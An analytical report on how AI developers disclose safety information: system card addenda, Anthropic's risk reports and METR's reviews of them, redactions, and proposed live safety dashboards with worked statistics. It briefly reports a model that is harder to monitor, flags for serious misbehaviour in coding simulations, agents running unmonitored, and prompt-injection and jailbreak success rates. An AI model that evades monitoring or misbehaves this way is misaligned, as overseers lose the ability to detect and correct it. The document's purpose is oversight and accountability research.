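An addendum is a short card that reports only how a new model differs from one already documented. OpenAI published its GPT-5 system card on August 7, 2025, an addendum for GPT-5.1 on November 12, and *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2, on December 11. The December update describes the approach to safety for the GPT-5.2 models as "largely the same" as in the two earlier documents.

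Someone who has read those documents can skip a lot, but a new customer has to read all three and can't tell from the word "largely" which of the older passages still hold. The word could mean that OpenAI repeated the tests and got similar results, or that it saw no reason to repeat them. A good addendum distinguishes repeated tests from inherited results, because only the repeated tests are evidence about the new model.

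OpenAI has continued the practice with GPT-6. The document for one new model is titled "Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card: GPT-6.1 Terra", so readers know which card to read first. Another addendum, dated October 29, covers an update to GPT-6 Luna that didn't change the model's name. An addendum makes sense here. A full card for every such update would be excessive, but if OpenAI had published nothing, customers would not have known that the model they were using differed from the documented one.

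The main drawback of reporting only changes is that it scatters the current description of a model across several documents. Legal publishers solve the same problem with laws by printing a consolidated text that incorporates all the amendments. A developer could do this for a family of models by keeping one current card and marking each result with the release on which it last ran the test.

### Seven findings on one page

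OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lightens the reading without shortening the card. It is a single web page of fewer than 1,000 words, which OpenAI published on the same day as the card, with a link to the full text at the bottom. It has seven findings:

| Finding | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Astra reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, so OpenAI strengthened its protections, including those inside the company | OpenAI's own threshold |
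| Astra is harder to jailbreak | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Astra is better aligned, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer's Astra uses tools | Its internal monitoring, which works in a similar way |
| Astra is harder to monitor | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Astra is safer when browsing and doing office work | GPT-5.6 Sol |
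| Astra handles high-risk requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Five of the seven are comparisons with the previous model. They suit a customer deciding whether to upgrade from Sol. For anyone else, "significantly more robust" than Sol could describe a very safe model or a mediocre one, and the page has almost no figures to show which. A regulator would also not find Astra's ratings for biology and AI self-improvement there, because they are only in the card.

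To its credit, OpenAI gave the one clearly bad result, on monitoring, more space than any other finding.

Short versions need correcting too. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to the full card about the limits of its alignment tests. That warning doesn't appear in the overview beside the claim that Astra is better aligned, and many more people will read the overview.

### How small changes add up

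An addendum usually compares a new model with a recent one, and a series of such comparisons can hide a steady decline. Take a model that wrongly complies with 1% of dangerous requests. Each new release is slightly worse, by 0.2 percentage points. The developer tests every release with 2,000 prompts and compares it only with the release before. After ten releases, the failure rate is:

1% + 10 × 0.2 points = 3%

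The rate has tripled, and the developer would probably have seen nothing wrong on the way. In the first comparison, it would expect 20 failures from the old model and 24 from the new one. The standard error, which measures how much a difference like this varies by chance, is:

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000 + 0.012 × 0.988 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0033

The standard error of the difference is 0.33 points. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about twice its standard error, so the threshold here is about 0.65 points. The true difference is less than a third of that. Later steps are even harder to detect because chance variation grows as failures become more common.

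| Release | True failure rate | Expected failures in 2,000 prompts | Difference from previous release, in standard errors | Difference from original model, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0% | 20 | – | – |
| 1st | 1.2% | 24 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4th | 1.8% | 36 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 7th | 2.4% | 48 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 10th | 3.0% | 60 | 0.4 | 4.5 |

Using more prompts would help, but the developer would need about 43,000 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the first step of the decline. Comparing every release with the original model requires no extra prompts and would probably reveal the decline by the fourth or fifth release. At Anthropic's average of 23 days between releases, that would take three to four months, and all ten releases would take less than eight months.

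Real regressions are rarely this regular, and small differences are easier to detect when both models get the same prompts. The example still shows why "no worse than the last model" is a weak claim when a developer has made it ten times in a row.

The developer should keep one fully assessed model as a fixed reference and report how every new model compares with both that reference and the previous release. It has to keep the exact version of the reference model running, because a later version with the same name may behave differently. It also has to retest the reference model whenever it changes a test.

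Comparing new models with a fixed reference can't reveal a danger that nobody tested for when the reference was new. So every few months the developer should also do a full review, reconsidering the threats and running new tests, and then adopt a newly assessed model as the reference.

Stating in advance which future models an assessment covers also makes it harder for a developer to stretch an old assessment to fit a new release. Anthropic tried this in October 2025 in a trial run for its later risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner, et al., 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions leading to catastrophe from that summer's models was very low but not negligible. According to METR (2025), which reviewed the pilot, Anthropic argued that this conclusion would also hold for future models within a stated scope.

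### The argument for a calendar

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies should have to disclose safety information on a calendar schedule instead of with each model release. He acknowledged that adding a requirement to releases is easier than creating a new process, because companies already test models and publish cards at that point, but he thought tying disclosure to releases had large downsides.

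One is that companies are in a great rush to release models, so anything that blocks a release gets done on time regardless of quality. Safety researchers then spend their time inefficiently, trying to finish a document by the deadline.

The other downsides concern internal deployment, which Greenblatt thinks is probably where most of the risk from AI comes from. By the time a company releases a model, it has usually been using it for a while, and someone could already have stolen it. A duty that applies just before release comes too late for those dangers and encourages people to think that a model is safe as long as nobody outside the company can use it. It also misses models that a company never releases, which matter most when they are far ahead of the public ones.

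He would prefer quarterly reports. Failing that, companies could publish within some period after each release, such as a month. If an internal model were considerably more capable than anything on sale and had been in use for long enough, the next quarterly report would have to cover it. Companies could delay some of this information by a few months to avoid revealing their plans.

Greenblatt also considered requiring companies to disclose information before using a model internally. He rejected this for the time being because it would worsen the rush and companies would strongly resist it. California has since used both kinds of timing, with public reports at release and quarterly private summaries on internal use.

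Greenblatt acknowledged that when reports follow a calendar, a model that arrives just after one can go without a full assessment for months, so the company has to rely on evidence about an earlier model. He thought this acceptable as long as progress is fairly slow and continuous and the safeguards have some margin. Ideally, the safeguards should be good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training within the next six months.

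That condition is harder to meet now. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, by its main measure. Six months at the new pace therefore bring as much progress as more than 11 months at the old one. To keep the amount of progress between reports constant, a company that used to report every six months would have to report every:

6 / 1.9 ≈ 3.2 months

METR's estimate is uncertain, but any figure well above one points the same way.

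Anthropic's first safety framework called for a comprehensive assessment after at most three months of improvements to a model. The company extended this to six months in October 2024, explaining that the shorter cycle had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. Reporting on a calendar therefore doesn't remove the conflict between speed and quality, but it does let a developer choose a date unrelated to a product launch, which it can miss by a week without losing sales.

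### How Anthropic's risk reports work

Anthropic's risk reports, introduced in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, are the closest thing in use to Greenblatt's proposal. The first had 104 pages, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The second, published on August 14, had 186, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. Reporting on a calendar hasn't reduced the total reading. Together, the August report and the Fable 5.1 card that followed it have 398 pages, more than the longest card Anthropic had published before then.

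#### Scope and timing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets the current rules. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. It covers every model publicly available on that date, as well as internal models that Anthropic has judged to pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those in earlier reports. Any internal model that does large-scale research entirely by itself is included automatically.

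Anthropic used all 30 days it had to publish its August report, which had a coverage date of July 15. The most capable model it assessed was the unreleased "Model 2", which a release-day card would not have covered. But the report left out Opus 5, which had been on sale for three weeks by then. The next report is due by mid-February 2027, and Anthropic has released six models, including Opus 5, since the July coverage date.

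Anthropic added the coverage date in July 2026 so that it wouldn't have to incorporate last-minute changes. It says it holds risk reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than system cards, and a cut-off makes that easier. The cut-off is a good idea as long as something else covers later changes.

Anthropic has promised individual analyses of much more capable public models and much riskier internal ones, which are meant to cover it. But the 30-day deadline for an internal model runs from when Anthropic concludes that the model is riskier, not from when employees start using it. Anthropic could therefore use a dangerous model for months without breaking the rule if it was slow to recognise the danger. Brinsa points out that one of the most useful facts METR obtained was when each unreleased model became available to most staff. The policy doesn't require risk reports to include these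 dates, but it should, because they would show how long Anthropic took to decide whether each model was riskier.

#### What goes into a report

In a system card, Anthropic mainly reports what a model can do and how it behaves. In a risk report, it must also estimate how much risk remains from each threat after its safeguards, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with other companies to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it.

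The August report follows this plan. In the misalignment chapter, Anthropic makes eight numbered claims, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that its analysis of threats is sufficient. It then lists four ways the argument could be wrong. As with Google's list of key assumptions, readers can see what depends on each claim, which is difficult in a card organised by test.

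Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report, including temporary ones, and reconsider earlier decisions to use new models internally. In August, this turned up two problems that a system card might never have covered, because neither belongs to a particular model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month gap in a safety filter. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and finding it led the company to raise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers a section of that report about a time when AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

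In August, Anthropic still rated the risks from misalignment, known chemical and biological weapons, and automated research no higher than "low". It was less sure of the automated research rating than it had been in February, because its best tests had saturated.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund welcomed the reports, partly because no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Their main reservation was that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

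#### A report that can't stop a release

No release has to wait for a risk report. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of the policy, regards this as an advantage because people can write more honestly when a bad finding won't delay a product. Williams and Freund say that under the older policy, the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly protections or a pause.

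Mowshowitz was sceptical at first because he thought three to six months was a long time between reports when new models came out every two months. He also asked how anyone could assess risk on a schedule that ignored releases. He became more positive once he understood that risk reports supplement the system cards, and that Anthropic would publish what had changed since the last report when it released an important new model. But he objected that nothing in the policy requires Anthropic to stop a release if it finds that the risk is high.

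Karnofsky is probably right about candour. Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing failure of its own filters in August, when no release depended on the report. But a candid report published after a release decision can only influence later ones. Someone still has to decide whether to release each model, and they need the evidence when they make that decision.

#### Cards as updates

In practice, the cards provide updates between risk reports. Each card's short update on misalignment is in effect an addendum to the risk report rather than to another card. This avoids much of the danger of chained comparisons, because every card can refer to the same August assessment until Anthropic replaces it in the next report.

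A periodic risk report only works if the system cards refer back to it. Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5.5 and biological weapons rests mostly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which came out after the August report. If later cards do the same, each new model will be judged against another released since the last risk report. One extra column in each card, with results for a model that report assessed in full, would prevent this.

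### Redactions and outside review

Anthropic may redact a risk report to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, protect public safety or preserve privacy. Since July it has had to disclose every redaction and try to give a brief reason. At least 200 employees must see the full text. Everyone with ordinary clearance gets a version with minimal redactions, whereas before July the policy promised them the full text. The change protects secrets better, but it leaves fewer people able to object that the public version is misleading.

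Marking redactions doesn't show readers everything that a public version leaves out. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic would have told readers more in August by describing its research speed-up as roughly two rather than less than two. Because the public sentence was complete, no redaction mark would have alerted readers to the doubts in the private version.

That is a strong argument for outside review, but the policy rarely requires it. Anthropic must get a full review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that outsiders can't judge the conclusions from the public text. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold. So Anthropic's decision in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it also affected whether the next report would need outside review. Anthropic can redact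 as much of that report as it thinks justified without getting a review, unless the Trust asks for one or Anthropic concludes that a model in the report has crossed the threshold.

The rules for a required review are good. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, or depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income and reputation. They receive a nearly unredacted report within a week of the board receiving it, and are asked to publish their comments within 30 days. The comments must cover the evidence, the reasoning and whether the redactions are reasonable. Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential.

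Anthropic says it does not get an outside review of its risk report every time because few organisations can do one and nobody has an established procedure. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organisations would help create them. Mowshowitz argues that a review would not hold up a release, since the risk report itself doesn't.

### What METR thought of the reports

Anthropic has sought reviews without being required to, and METR has published three on sections of the two risk reports.

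| Review published | Section reviewed | Anthropic's rating | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2026 | Automated research, February report | Very low | Agreed with the rating, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| October 20, 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Low | Tentatively agreed, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities |
| November 5, 2026 | Automated research, August report | Low | Agreed, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold |

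In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating research in an important field. METR also found a small mistake in which Anthropic had counted one person's blank survey answer as a "no". It expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review, but advised readers to use its review of the original.

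The most serious reservations are in the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR. Their best guess was that the risk from the July models was low, but they put this down mainly to what the models couldn't do, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

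A low risk rating that rests on limited capabilities becomes weaker with every stronger model. If the methods might miss a rise in risk, a later card that repeats "low" adds little reassurance. METR's agreement also concerned models from July 15, and Anthropic had released five more by the time METR published it 97 days later.

Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions made the company look better, whatever the reason for them. A reader of the public report could not have known this, and would reasonably have trusted the monitoring more than METR did.

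Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report, so they could criticise its argument but couldn't look for evidence that Anthropic had left out of both versions. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped METR from publishing it. It did neither, and the small changes METR made after hearing Anthropic's comments didn't alter any conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows that the company has a veto may write more cautiously.

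METR should have better conditions for its next reviews. According to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. The METR staff also have company computers and office space, and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish. If the arrangement lasts, they will have spent up to four months inside the company when the next risk report is due.

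## Continuously updated safety dashboards

A safety dashboard is a public page of safety measurements that is updated between releases. It could catch problems that arise in a product when no new model is due, which cards and risk reports usually miss. In July 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. Tests before release could not have caught the fault, because xAI introduced it afterwards. Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that xAI's August 2025 risk framework still described no measures to prevent unauthorised changes to the system prompt.

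OpenAI and Anthropic both have pages that look like dashboards, but the model results on them come mostly from tests that the companies run around a release.

### What the developers publish

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) opened on May 14, 2025. Readers can pick a test and compare several OpenAI models on it. The hub began with four kinds of text-only test:

- Disallowed content: does the model refuse requests that break OpenAI's policies, and still answer harmless ones?
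- Jailbreaks: does it hold out against prompts designed to get past its training? On one test, StrongReject, the score counts only the 10% of techniques that work best against each prompt.
- Hallucinations: how often does it get facts wrong when it can't browse the web?
- Instruction hierarchy: when instructions conflict, does it put the system message above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's?

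OpenAI promised to update the hub "periodically" but gave no schedule, and it described the results as only a snapshot of a subset of its tests. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) objected that OpenAI both runs the tests and chooses which results to share. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) still listed the hub among the company's transparency measures that autumn.

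OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.5 card that it replaced the hub's StrongReject test with a harder one before launching GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It had also introduced harder tests of disallowed content. Both decisions were sensible, but they mean that readers can't use the cards to extend the hub's 2025 scores to 2026 models.

OpenAI describes its newer deployment safety site as covering how deployed models perform and what the company does to improve over time, but the front page is a list of cards and addenda. Having them in one place is useful, as long as they stay easy to find. On September 5, 2026, ConductAtlas noted in its *Change record* (2026) that several cards and technical reports had dropped off the list on another OpenAI safety page when the company added a "Load more" button. They were probably still one click away, and ConductAtlas rated the change as minor.

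Anthropic's Transparency Hub has a plain-language summary of each model's system card. The edition dated October 2, 2026 includes Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, so one model's launch figures stay up when the next model arrives. Anthropic reports there that, in a test of prompt injection, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. Attacks still succeed more often when the model operates a computer through its screen (24.4%) than when it is coding (0.2%).

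But the topics change from one summary to the next. The Sonnet 5.5 summary covers political even-handedness and honesty, while the Haiku 5.5 summary covers elections and agentic safety. Anthropic compares each model with some others on these topics, but readers can't track a fixed set of measures across the whole series.

### Figures from live use

OpenAI has come close to publishing a rate from live use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took recent GPT-5.4 conversations, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. Software labelled the new replies, and the company used the labels to estimate that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would potentially break OpenAI's harassment policy before any other safeguards acted. It expected the real rate to be lower because of those safeguards, and warned that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

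This is a one-off forecast of live behaviour, and OpenAI could later publish the actual figure. In the card for its GPT-Live voice models, OpenAI says its monitoring lets it measure how common violations are, and in the GPT-5.6 card it says it keeps monitoring its disallowed-content categories after launch. So OpenAI already has much of what a dashboard needs.

OpenAI does publish some counts from live use, such as half-yearly figures for the reports it has sent to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These are useful for accountability but hard to interpret as a measure of safety. One user or image can produce several reports, and a rise can reflect either more abuse or better detection.

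The best illustration of what is missing comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) card for the August updates. OpenAI tested the new default models for ChatGPT beside two earlier updates of the model they replaced. One test simulates long conversations about self-harm with a difficult user, and a higher score is better:

| Version | Self-harm score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.852 |
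| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.901 |

Sol scored significantly worse than the June update, though better than the May one. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tested Sol in online experiments. It reported both findings and promised to keep monitoring after launch to work out why the results differed. The answer matters to anyone who relies on ChatGPT in a school or clinic. It would probably arrive when no new document was due, so a dashboard would be the natural place to publish it.

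Outside pressure to publish such rates is weak. Wan and colleagues added seven indicators on post-release monitoring to their 2025 index, but these mainly cover policies and procedures, such as bug bounties and incident reporting.

### Dashboards run by outsiders

Some outside groups now keep their own running tables of safety results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in November 2026. The company's researchers write the tests, keep the questions private, run the tests on each new release and publish every result. On the test of safeguards against chemical misuse, a single attack had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

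Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on December 1. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, and measures whether models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The launch article keeps the original results and a separate leaderboard shows the current ones, so readers can see what has changed. The Center for AI Safety posts its own evaluations on a similar page, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

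These pages solve the problem of developers evaluating their own models, and they make companies much easier to compare. But they too consist of test results. An outsider can't count violations in a company's traffic or check whether its filters were running on a given day.

### The GovAI proposal

A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Chan, a researcher at the governance centre GovAI, wants developers to report regularly on how closely their models follow these specs after release. Chan suggests that the reports could be separate periodic documents, regular updates to system cards, or real-time dashboards.

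Developers would report results separately for each rule in the spec. OpenAI's rule on honesty, for example, includes separate rules against lying and for expressing uncertainty, and a model could follow one much better than the other. Developers would also explain how they measure compliance and list serious violations, along with what they found and what they changed. They could make a particular employee responsible and say which decisions a measure might affect, such as whether to return to an earlier version of the model.

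This plan is attractive because the company has already written the standard, so people can check whether Claude does what Anthropic says it should without first agreeing on a definition of safety. However, some rules are much easier to grade than others. It is fairly simple to check whether a model produced banned content, but much harder to check whether it balanced two principles well. Chan also worries that developers would make their specs vaguer, or leave out difficult promises, to get better results.

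### Dynamic safety cases

Other proposals come from engineering and build on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In a *dynamic* safety case, engineers connect parts of the argument to measurements from the working system, and someone must review the argument if a measurement is bad.

A well-developed model comes from self-driving cars. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires "safety performance indicators", each of which ties a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the claim is false if the measurement crosses its threshold, but can also be false while the measurement stays within the threshold.

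The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading ones, such as a fail-safe that activates unexpectedly. It doesn't accept lagging indicators alone, because they show a problem only after the event. Depending on the danger, a company might slow its cars down, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, take the whole fleet off the road.

Ratiu and colleagues also propose checking whether the indicators work. If a serious loss occurs and none of the lower-level indicators has moved, the company was measuring the wrong things. This would be a good rule for AI developers, who will almost certainly choose some poor measures at first.

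Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, apply the idea to AI systems that keep changing. To argue that a system is still safe after an update, a developer would show that:

1. it followed its procedure for making changes
2. the new version is not significantly worse than the old one or an alternative system
3. the indicators remain within limits that it declared in advance
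4. someone approved the revised argument, and a record of this exists

Every piece of evidence carries a date and a link to earlier versions. The third condition, a limit set in advance, is the most valuable because it is difficult to explain away later. The second condition also needs a comparison with a fixed reference model, as a chain of addenda does. The approach also needs more trials. The paper's case study, a system that helps a government assess tenders, uses a different pattern, which is meant for comparing an AI with the people it replaces.

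*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that a safety case list the events that should trigger a review, including model updates, jumps in ability, new uses and new information about threats, and state the conditions under which the case stops being valid. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants couldn't agree on how often to update a risk model. Most thought that important new evidence should prompt an update and that a fixed schedule alone wasn't enough.

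Developers' own rules can be looser. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, safety cases may change "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reasonably calls for more detail on what would make a change necessary. A published alarm level would supply that detail. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published studies, describes existing arrangements in some other fields where monitoring triggers a new safety evaluation when conditions change.

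### A workable design

A frontier developer should start with a few measures that could each change a decision. These six would cover most of the ground:

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies in ordinary use | A random sample of conversations, with software grading them and people checking some of the grades | A bad update or system prompt |
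| Harmless requests refused | The same sample | Filters that are too strict |
| Coverage of filters and monitors | The share of traffic that passed through each one | A filter that someone forgot to switch on |
| Strength of filters | Planted attacks that the filters ought to stop | A filter that runs but no longer works |
| Fixed behaviour tests | Private test questions, put to the version customers get | Changes to a model whose name stays the same |
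| Serious incidents | Staff, users and outside researchers | Failures that the other measures missed |

Coverage may be the most useful of these, and it probably takes little work to measure. A daily comparison of all traffic with the traffic that went through each filter and monitor might have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap and its unmonitored agents within days.

Much of the data for a dashboard should already exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's code and a US government risk profile both call for monitoring after release. The paper divides the monitoring data into how businesses build models into products, how people use those products, and reports of harm. A dashboard would make a small part of this data public.

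Each measure then needs enough detail for a stranger to interpret it. Here is an entry for an imaginary model, with invented figures:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Share of replies that break the harassment policy, before filters |
| Claim it supports | Claim 4 in the system card: harassment is rare in ordinary use |
| Model version | Build of November 3, with system prompt 12 |
| Test version | Policy of September 1, grading software version 4 |
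| Sample | 100,000 replies from November 30, one per conversation |
| Result | 58 flagged, or 0.058% |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 0.044% to 0.075% |
| Update rule | Daily, with a note of any change to the model, prompt or grader |
| Alarm level | 86 or more flagged in a day |
| Response | Investigate within two working days and publish the finding |
| Owner | A named person with authority to withdraw an update |
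| Change log | Every correction, with the old figure, the date and the reason |

The version needs a date because two versions can share a name. In August 2026, for example, ChatGPT used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while OpenAI's coding and work products still used the July version.

Changes to the tests themselves are harder to handle. OpenAI warns that scores in different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets all change. Developers can fix this by running the old and new tests side by side for about a month and publishing both sets of scores, so that readers can see how much of a jump in scores comes from the new test.

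Setting an alarm level and naming an owner who must respond to it addresses a weakness in current safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and don't make clear who decides.

Developers should also break some figures down by group. OpenAI published a card in November 2026 for software that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* that the software's main signal caught about 61.3% of such images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A single overall figure would have hidden this gap. They credit OpenAI for publishing it, and expect the company to investigate the cause and demonstrate improvement. OpenAI will have to publish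 the same figures again to show that the gap has narrowed.

The routine work of keeping a dashboard current could be small, and investigating the alarms would take most of the time. *A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, a rough draft on LessWrong, proposes a machine-readable card that can update itself and publish a feed of changes. It estimates that a basic card would take four to ten hours to set up and about an hour per update. That is far too low for a document like Anthropic's, but it might be about right for keeping six measures current once the software exists.

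### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a developer expands its dashboard to 20 measures and checks them every day, and each has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The expected number of false alarms per day is:

20 × 0.05 = 1

If the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

So the dashboard would show at least one false warning on almost two days out of three, and about 365 false warnings a year. If the measures tend to move together, the total stays the same but the warnings come in clusters. Within weeks, staff and journalists would stop taking them seriously.

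To get only one false alarm a year from all 20 measures, the developer would have to set the rate for each check at:

1 / (20 × 365) ≈ 0.00014, or 0.014%

A threshold this strict makes real problems harder to detect, but a larger sample helps. Suppose the normal rate of harassment is OpenAI's estimate of 0.056%, and a bad update doubles it. With a sample of 10,000 replies a day, the developer would normally expect 5.6 flagged replies and would have to set the alarm at 17. The doubled rate would reach that number on only about 6% of days. With 100,000 replies a day, the developer would normally expect 56 flagged replies and could set the alarm at 86, which would catch the doubling on the first day more than 99% of the time.

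Slow changes need a separate check. If the rate rises by 10%, the daily figure goes from 56 to about 62, which is well within ordinary variation. Over 30 days, the total goes from 1,680 to 1,848. That rise is roughly four times the standard error of the first total, which is about 41, so it is easy to detect. The developer should therefore check daily for sudden changes and monthly, against a fixed reference, for slow ones.

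These calculations assume that replies are independent, so the sample includes only one per conversation. They also assume that the grading software makes the same mistakes every day. An update to the grader can trigger or suppress an alarm even if the model hasn't changed.

### Objections

A page of figures can look like proof of safety without containing any argument. Chan accepts that a score of 95%, or a difference between 95% and 98%, may not mean much. Likewise, a reader can't tell from the harassment rate above whether 0.056% is acceptable. This is a good reason to keep system cards, but a much weaker objection to publishing dashboards alongside them, provided that every measure refers to a claim in the card or risk report. Anthropic already numbers the claims in part of its risk report, so it could mark which ones have a live measure. If a measure then set off an alarm, Anthropic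 would have to explain whether the corresponding claim still holds.

Web pages are also easy to change without notice. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) lists 11 changes to the page with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card between July 6, 2026, when monitoring began, and August 20, all to layout or to links to other OpenAI posts. A substantive change could easily go unnoticed among so many trivial ones. A developer could prevent this by publishing the measurements as a separate data file, adding new figures without overwriting old ones, and letting outsiders keep copies. Outsiders could then prove that a figure had changed, but an auditor would still have to check whether the original figure was right.

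A company may also be tempted to improve its dashboard numbers without improving the product. If it has to publish 20 numbers, it will work on those 20 and may neglect the rest. It might train on questions like those in the test, or loosen its definition of a violation, which can be hard to distinguish from an honest correction. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, below GPT-5.4's 0.943. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the cause was requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. It rightly left the low score in the table and explained it in a note. Private tests like Gray Swan's help, and live rates are harder to train for because users supply the prompts. But the company still controls the grader, so a steady improvement in a live rate is much more trustworthy if an outsider has regraded some of the old conversations.

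Calculating a live rate reduces users' privacy, because a person or a program has to read what they wrote. Companies already do this to enforce their rules, though, and a dashboard needs only the totals. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for a study of chatbots and mental health. AI companies scanned a week of their users' chats and gave anonymised patterns to the nonprofit Transluce, which used them to build simulated conversations. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes Anthropic's Clio system, which sorts chats into groups and labels them, partly to find uses that nobody had thought to look for.

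Protecting privacy can distort the figures. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations made GPT-5.5 appear to invent facts more often than it did. Some business customers also don't let a developer keep their conversations, so a live rate may exclude them. The dashboard should state what share of traffic the sample leaves out, and withhold any count small enough to identify someone.

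Attackers would read the dashboard too. Chan warns that a list of monitoring measures could help them undermine filters. If the dashboard reported that the biology filter was down, they could exploit the outage. When a measure like this fails, the developer should tell a regulator at once and the public after fixing the problem. It should also commit to a maximum delay, such as 90 days, so that it can't put off telling the public indefinitely.

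The hardest cases are dangers too rare for any live rate to capture. Suppose that experts make five serious attempts in a year to get help with a biological weapon, in a product with 10 billion conversations. A developer that samples 100,000 a day would look at 36.5 million, or 0.365% of the total. The chance that its sample includes even one of the five is:

1 − (1 − 0.00365)^5 ≈ 0.018

That is less than 2%, and an expert's questions might look harmless anyway. Readers would learn almost nothing about this risk from a long row of zeros on the dashboard. Leading indicators are more useful: how many planted attacks the filters stop, how much traffic they cover, and how many hours a skilled red team needs to get past them. These can show that the protections work as the developer says, but judging whether they are enough still requires expert trials and an argument that people can read.

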